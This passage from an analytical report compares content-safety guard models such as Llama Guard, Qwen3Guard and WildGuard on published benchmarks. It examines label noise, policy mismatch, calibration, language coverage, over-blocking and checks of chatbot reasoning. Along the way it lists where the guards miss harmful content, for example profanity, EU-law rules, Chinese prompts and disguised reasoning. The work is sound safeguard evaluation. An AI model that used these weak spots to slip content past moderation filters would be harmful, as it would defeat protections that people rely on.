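| StrongREJECT | 154 | 0 | 93% |
| HarmBench | 103 | 0 | 92% |

HarmBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests, the kind of message Meta built Llama Guard to catch. RealToxicityPrompts, which supplies 73% of the unsafe items and all the safe ones, instead consists of sentence openings from the web. Researchers use them to test whether a language model will continue them with something toxic. The dataset's toxicity scores come from the Perspective API, one of the moderation services that Meta compared with the first Llama Guard in 2023. Harsh and colleagues counted an item as unsafe if the highest of seven such scores was above 0.5, so a guard does well on most of this benchmark by agreeing with Perspective. Bassani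 and Sanchez had excluded RealToxicityPrompts from GuardBench because its labels were automatic.

The labels also depend partly on text that the guards never saw. Harsh and colleagues averaged Perspective's scores for the opening of each sentence and its continuation, but they tested the guards only on the openings. A mild opening with a very abusive continuation could therefore count as unsafe. BeaverTails may have a similar problem, since its annotators judged chatbots' answers along with the questions.

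### How much does policy mismatch explain?

Here is the recall of three models in each category. EthicalEye is a small toxic-language classifier that was not designed for chatbots.

| Category | Llama Guard 4 | Nemotron Safety Guard | EthicalEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 81.5% | 93.1% | 41.6% |
| Violence | 80.7% | 95.6% | 18.6% |
| Health misinformation | 57.4% | 73.8% | 21.5% |
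| Hate speech | 32.8% | 70.8% | 48.3% |
| Sexual content | 29.7% | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Threats | 20.5% | 61.2% | 44.2% |
| Harassment | 18.6% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Profanity | 12.1% | 85.0% | 92.3% |

Llama Guard 4 did worst on profanity, the easiest category to catch with a list of keywords. This is evidence against Harsh and colleagues' claim that Llama Guard matches keywords and doesn't understand meaning. They infer this from the gap between its scores on what they call explicit harms (violence and self-harm) and implicit ones (threats, harassment and profanity). If Llama Guard matched keywords, its scores would look more like EthicalEye's.

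Meta's policy is a better explanation because it has categories for violent crime and self-harm but none for profanity, harassment or threats, the three categories with the lowest recall. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, shows that NVIDIA's policy includes all three. NVIDIA's model caught most of the content in each. According to IBM Research, IBM trained Granite Guardian to flag profane language. Granite Guardian caught 83% of the profanity.

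The low recall on hate speech and sexual content is harder to excuse. Meta's policy covers both, though it defines hate narrowly as demeaning people for characteristics such as race or religion, and sexual content as erotica. A sentence fragment with a crude sexual word could get a high score from Perspective without breaking Meta's rule. That may account for some of the misses, but WildGuard caught 81% of the hate speech and 73% of the sexual content with the same noisy labels.

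Excluding RealToxicityPrompts gives a rough estimate of its effect. On the other three sources combined, Llama Guard 4's recall is about 64%, nearly twice its overall figure, but its rank rises only from twelfth to tenth. Some policy mismatch remains, because BeaverTails has a lower threshold for unsafe content than Meta's policy. Even so, the mismatch explains the low recall better than it explains the low rank.

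A more direct test would be to put the eight categories into Llama Guard 4's input and run it again. Harsh and colleagues did something similar with gpt-oss-safeguard, writing its policies from their categories, but it still caught only 9% of the profanity and 37% of the violence. The same model did well in Mistral's tests, so its low recall here may be due to the labels or the way the researchers ran it. Llama Guard might still have scored poorly with a matching policy.

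The toxicity cut-off also affects the scores. When Harsh and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, so that only the more toxic items from RealToxicityPrompts counted as unsafe, Llama Guard 4's recall rose to 50%. Its F1 rose to 51%, while Qwen3Guard's fell from 76% to 49%. The researchers correctly say that the models' ranking by recall hardly changes. They also defend 0.5 as the cut-off at which F1 peaks, but in their results the top five models all have a higher F1 at 0.4.

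### The "controversial" label

Harsh and colleagues ranked Qwen3Guard first, counting its third label, "controversial", as unsafe. If that label counts as safe, the model drops to tenth.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" as unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" as safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 61.3% | 7% |
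| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 78.5% | 46.8% | 11% |

The false positive rates follow from the published recall and precision. Qwen3Guard ranked first while flagging almost half of the safe items, which would make it unusable in many products if the labels were right. Its lead over Llama Guard 4 is more secure, because it catches more unsafe items and raises fewer false alarms even when "controversial" counts as safe.

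Counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe lowers its F1 on ToxicChat, as the Qwen team's own results showed, but raises it on NVIDIA's Aegis set. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which introduces another rival model, gives the 8B version of Qwen3Guard an F1 of 91.4 on Aegis with "controversial" as unsafe and 76.0 with it as safe. A researcher could move Qwen3Guard several places up or down a ranking by choosing which of the two sets to include.

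### Rankings with other kinds of test data

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its test data on more than 150 published policy documents, including social networks' rules, employers' codes of conduct and government regulations. (PolyGuard, without the hyphen, is an unrelated guard model.) For each rule, language models with few safety restrictions wrote examples that broke it, and the researchers then generated matching examples that complied. The dataset has over 100,000 items, about half of them unsafe. The work is less independent than GuardBench, because two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund it.

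Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of about 47% across eight subject areas, ranking eleventh of 19 models. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 was twelfth, and a Granite Guardian model came first with 77%. Llama Guard 4 did worst on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act and data protection law, where it caught less than 4% of the violations. Few of those rules resemble anything in Meta's policy.

Kang and colleagues also found that the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8B version, 0.485 to 0.423, and took this as evidence that larger guards are not always better. The scores don't support that conclusion, because the 1B model's F1 and recall imply a precision of about 50% in every subject area, which random guessing would match on a test where half the items are unsafe. Flagging every item would give an F1 of 0.67, higher than either model's.

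Their results for Instagram are more informative, because Meta owns Instagram and its policies should match Llama Guard's more closely. Average F1 over 23 categories rose from 0.294 for Llama Guard 1 to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. Much of the gain came from categories that the first version barely detected, such as misinformation, where F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692. On hate speech, version 4 scored 0.734, slightly below version 3's 0.777. An F1 of 0.734 requires a recall of at least 58%, compared with the 33% that Harsh and colleagues measured for hate speech. So Llama Guard 4 seems to detect hate speech considerably better in examples written to break a stated rule than in fragments scored by Perspective.

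Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, many of them disguised. They also tested the guards on chatbots' final answers and on their reasoning, the working that some models write out before answering. Three large language models voted on the labels. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
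| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |

Llama Guard 3 came twelfth on prompts and Llama Guard 4 fourteenth. On reasoning, only the first Llama Guard did worse than Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 was also the only one of the 18 models to score lower on Chinese prompts (57.4) than on English ones (69.1). Meta does not list Chinese among the model's supported languages.

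The test may favour some of the leaders. The unsafe prompts come from the S-Eval dataset, and several of its creators also worked on YuFeng-XGuard. One of the three labelling models is a Qwen model, and PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard are fine-tuned Qwen models. WildGuard has no such connection and is older than Llama Guard 4, yet it leads Llama Guard 4 by 20 points on prompts.

Wu and colleagues, like Harsh and colleagues, found that Llama Guard 4 misses unsafe content far more often than it flags safe content. The two studies disagree about gpt-oss-safeguard, which ranks sixth on prompts in one and thirteenth in the other. It is also unclear whether Llama Guard 4 improved on version 3. Wu and colleagues found version 4 worse on prompts, reasoning and answers, while Kang and colleagues found it slightly better overall.

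## Tests of particular weaknesses

A developer cannot learn from an overall ranking whether a guard model will block innocent customers or whether it works in Bengali, so several research teams have tested one property at a time. Llama Guard does well on some of these tests, and where it does badly, its rivals often do too.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

PHTest is a collection of prompts such as "How to kill a mosquito", which is harmless but contains an alarming verb. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) used the harmless prompts in PHTest to measure how often guard models block messages they should allow. The paper also introduced a rival model, LLaDA-Guard, which classifies a message by reconstructing it rather than by predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides some of the message's words and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming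 the message is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It then chooses the label that gave the better reconstruction.

The table shows the share of harmless PHTest prompts that each guard let through, then its average scores on six public test sets that mix safe and unsafe items.

| Model | Harmless prompts let through | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 94.8% | 78.1 | 87.3 |
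| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 93.2% | 75.8 | 84.1 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 98.0% | 35.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict mode) | 80.2% | 82.8 | 94.1 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 77.0% | 84.8 | 92.7 |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 87.9% | 84.9 | 92.7 |

Llama Guard 3 wrongly flags about 5% of the harmless prompts and Llama Guard 4 about 7%, compared with 20% for Qwen3Guard and 23% for WildGuard. A guard could score 100% on this test by never flagging anything, and ShieldGemma comes close to doing that. On the mixed sets, both Llama Guard versions have more than twice ShieldGemma's F1 but trail LLaDA-Guard by 7 and 9 points.

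Much of version 3's gap comes from one dataset, ToxicChat, where its AUPRC is 57.9, against 84.5 for LLaDA-Guard. On the other five datasets, its AUPRC averages 93.2, about a point below LLaDA-Guard's, but its F1 is still 3.5 points lower. Version 3 ranks unsafe items there almost as well as LLaDA-Guard but apparently flags too few of them, which was also version 1's problem in the Aegis experiment.

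Other tests also suggest that over-blocking is not one of Llama Guard's main faults. Lek and colleagues also used NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attempts to hijack a chatbot. Llama Guard 3 flagged one of them and Llama Guard 4 flagged three, compared with five each for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard and 20 for Granite Guardian. Alibaba, which was also promoting a model, reports a similar pattern in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026). On OR-Bench, a test of over-blocking, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 36.7 and Llama Guard 4 had 34.0. WildGuard had 9.2, and Qwen3Guard 8B had 10.0 in strict mode and 21.5 in loose mode. Only Alibaba's two models scored higher than Llama Guard, at about 42.

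Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* gives Llama Guard 3 a false positive rate of 2.8% on XSTest, another set with harmless but alarming prompts, and 12.6% on OR-Bench. The page doesn't specify whether these figures are for the 1B or the 8B model. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if the dataset version, labelling, metric, threshold and test software all match. These rates can't be ranked against the PHTest figures, though the differences among them show how much a false positive rate depends on the choice of harmless prompts.

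### Is version 4 worse than version 3?

Llama Guard 4 usually scores below version 3 in tests outside Meta, at least on text. Lek and colleagues found a lower F1 for version 4 on five of their six mixed sets. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, version 4 scores lower on 16 of 17 general test sets, averaging 68.1 against 73.6 on prompts and 67.9 against 72.8 on answers. In both papers, the exception is BeaverTails, where version 4 leads by about two points.

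A different threshold would not fix this, because version 4 also ranks unsafe items less well, with the lower AUPRC on five of Lek and colleagues' six sets.

The two papers are only partly independent evidence because all six of Lek and colleagues' mixed sets are among Alibaba's 17. The Qwen team's results, which also favour version 3, come largely from the same public datasets. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence for version 3 because they wrote new labels for TRACE, had no guard model to promote, and found version 4 worse on every kind of text. But Kang and colleagues found version 4 slightly better on examples written to break specific rules, and Meta reports an 8-point gain in English on its own private test set. Both sets of results could be right if version 4 fits Meta's newer data better and older public data worse. Text comparisons also don't measure how well version 4 handles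 images.

### Confidence scores

A developer who wants to send doubtful messages to a human reviewer needs to know when the guard is unsure. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a guard checks 100 messages. On 80 of them it is 95% confident on average but gets only 60 right, or 75%. On the other 20 it is 60% confident and gets 12 right, or 60%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the large group and zero in the small one, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16 points. This average is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

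ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where group m contains nₘ of the N messages. A perfectly calibrated guard has an ECE of zero.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this for nine guard models, including the first three versions of Llama Guard. They had no guard model of their own. These are some of the average errors:

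| Model | ECE on prompts | ECE on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 28.5% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 26.1% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| MD-Judge | not tested | 11.4% |

Every model scored above 10%, which Liu and colleagues treat as poor. The usual fault was overconfidence. On WildGuard's test prompts, both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

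Some of this error comes from differences between the datasets' policies and Meta's. If a dataset labels a message unsafe and Meta's policy allows it, a confident "safe" from Llama Guard counts as an overconfident mistake. Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error was 8.8% on HarmBench's plainly harmful requests but 33.4% on the Aegis set, which follows NVIDIA's broader policy.

Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 moves the probabilities closer to 50% without changing any verdict. This left Llama Guard 3's error on prompts at 16.1% and cut its error on responses only to 22.0%. Contextual calibration measures a model's bias on a blank message and corrects for it. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank message a 90.5%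 probability of being safe. Correcting for this lowered its error on prompts to 15.4% but raised it on responses to 30.6%.

Lek and colleagues later found Llama Guard 3 better calibrated than most of the 13 models they tested. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.5%, the second-lowest after LLaDA-Guard's 8.8%, while Llama Guard 4's was 12.7%. On the three prompt sets that both teams used, Lek and colleagues' figures for Llama Guard 3 are about half of Liu and colleagues', so the absolute values seem to depend on details of the set-up.

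Version 4 did far worse on negative log-likelihood, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. It scored 1.69, against 0.47 for version 3 and no more than 0.64 for any other model. A guard that gave every message a 50% chance of being unsafe would score 0.69. Version 4's verdicts are much more accurate than chance, so its high score probably comes from a minority of errors made with near-total confidence. Lowering the threshold would catch such errors only if the new threshold were extremely low.

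### Languages

Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama Guard 3 and 4. *PolyGuard* (2025), which also introduced a rival guard model, has a test set covering 17 languages, so at least nine fall outside Meta's list. Its data combine real multilingual conversations with human-checked machine translations of WildGuard's English data. *YuFeng-XGuard*, from Alibaba, reports F1 scores for many guard models on this set. Comparing those scores with the same models' scores on WildGuard's English prompts gives a rough estimate of how much each model's performance drops outside English.

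| Model | English prompts | Prompts in 17 languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.8 | 68.5 | −5.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 71.5 | 62.4 | −9.1 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.4 | 74.7 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict mode) | 88.5 | 86.6 | −1.9 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 87.6 | 86.0 | −1.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 86.6 | 85.8 | −0.8 |

WildGuard, which was trained on English data, has a larger drop in score outside English than Llama Guard 3 or 4 but still scores higher than both. Scores for guards with broad multilingual training fall very little. Llama Guard's low multilingual scores therefore come mostly from its low scores in English, and partly from the change of language. On answers in the 17 languages, Llama Guard 3 scored 66.3 and Llama Guard 4 scored 54.7, while YuFeng-XGuard had the highest score, 79.2.

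Blatantly harmful requests are easier to catch. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) includes a test on 100 such prompts in six languages. Because every prompt is harmful, the reported scores convert directly into the number caught, but the test can't measure false alarms. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 caught 98 in English and 91 in Bengali, a language Meta does not list as supported. The 1B version also caught 98 in English but only 61 in Bengali. The paper's own 3B model caught 82 in Bengali, so the 8B version's better result comes from a competitor's paper.

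Guard models often perform worse outside English, but not always. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, though it wrongly classes Llama Guard 3 as an English-only model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, most guards did better in Chinese than in English. Llama Guard 3 scored 69.5 on final answers in Chinese and 64.7 in English, but Llama Guard 4 scored 59.9 in Chinese and 64.0 in English.

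### Finance, medicine and law

Technical vocabulary can hide a harmful purpose. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to obscure high haircuts may be planning to mislead investors. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset around cases like this while developing a guard model for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful prompts about them, and made harmless prompts from Wikipedia articles. Three language models labelled everything, and the researchers kept only the items that at least two models put in the same category. Team members with banking experience checked the finance labels in the test set, but no specialists checked the medical and legal labels.

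The test set has 2,275 items. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 59.3 | 46.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5 | 75.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Aegis Defensive | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |

Llama Guard 3 scores 8 points lower on specialist prompts than its average on six general prompt sets in the same paper. WildGuard shows no such drop. But on specialist answers, Llama Guard 3 scores 7 points higher than WildGuard and 17 points higher than its own average on general test sets. This may be because full answers make explicit the harm that is only implied in short technical questions.

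Choi and colleagues made ExpGuard's training data in the same way as the test set, which gives ExpGuard an advantage. When they removed the specialist examples from the training data, its F1 on prompts fell to 85.3, about level with WildGuard, but its F1 on responses stayed at 92.0. Specialist training therefore accounts for about 8 points of ExpGuard's 22-point lead over Llama Guard 3 on prompts and very little of its lead on responses.

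Some of the labels are debatable, too. One prompt labeled harmful asks how to carry out arbitrage betting, placing bets with several bookmakers to profit whatever the result. Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a note that this isn't always illegal, although many betting platforms forbid it. A guard applying Meta's policy could reasonably classify the question as safe.

### Answers and written reasoning

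A guard needs the prompt to classify a chatbot's answer, but it should not rate a harmless answer as harmful just because the prompt is. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing answers with a single space. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank answer a 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt and a 16% chance after an unsafe one. Versions 1 and 2 behaved similarly.

Lek and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 250 safe answers, pairing each with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers flagged rose by 21 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. It rose by 31 points for WildGuard, 42 for Qwen3Guard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which they attribute to those models' separate input formats for prompts and answers. Llama Guard's input also states whether to check the user or the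 chatbot, but this evidently isn't enough to stop the prompt from affecting how it classifies the answer. Ordinary test sets can hide the problem, because a guard that relies on the prompt loses little accuracy when most harmful answers follow harmful prompts.

Guards can also check a chatbot's written reasoning. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. In its reasoning, the model describes ways to do it, but it then refuses in its answer. To build TRACE, Wu and colleagues had four models, two of them altered to rarely refuse, write reasoning and answers. They kept 5,000 combinations of prompt, reasoning and answer. They gave each guard the prompt and the reasoning, treating the reasoning much like an answer.

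The 18 guards averaged an F1 of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on reasoning. Between prompts and reasoning, F1 fell by 27 points for WildGuard, 16 for Llama Guard 4, 13 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 10 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Most guards are weaker on reasoning, and their developers trained them mainly on prompts and final answers. The guards resist some types of evasion better than others, and Wu and colleagues found one type that none of the 18 handles well.

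Llama Guard's scores on reasoning are low even in absolute terms. Since 46% of the reasoning is unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 63. Llama Guard 3 only matches that, and Llama Guard 4 scores 12 points lower. But F1 overstates the problem because it doesn't count the safe reasoning that Llama Guard correctly leaves unflagged.

Some of TRACE's other results are hard to reconcile with earlier tests. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flag much safe content. But all three sizes of ShieldGemma let through at least 89% of PHTest's harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 2 caused refusals of under 1% of harmless prompts in the WildGuard experiment. The difference may come from the test data or from how Wu and colleagues ran those models. If it comes from how they ran them, the other guards' scores also call for some caution.
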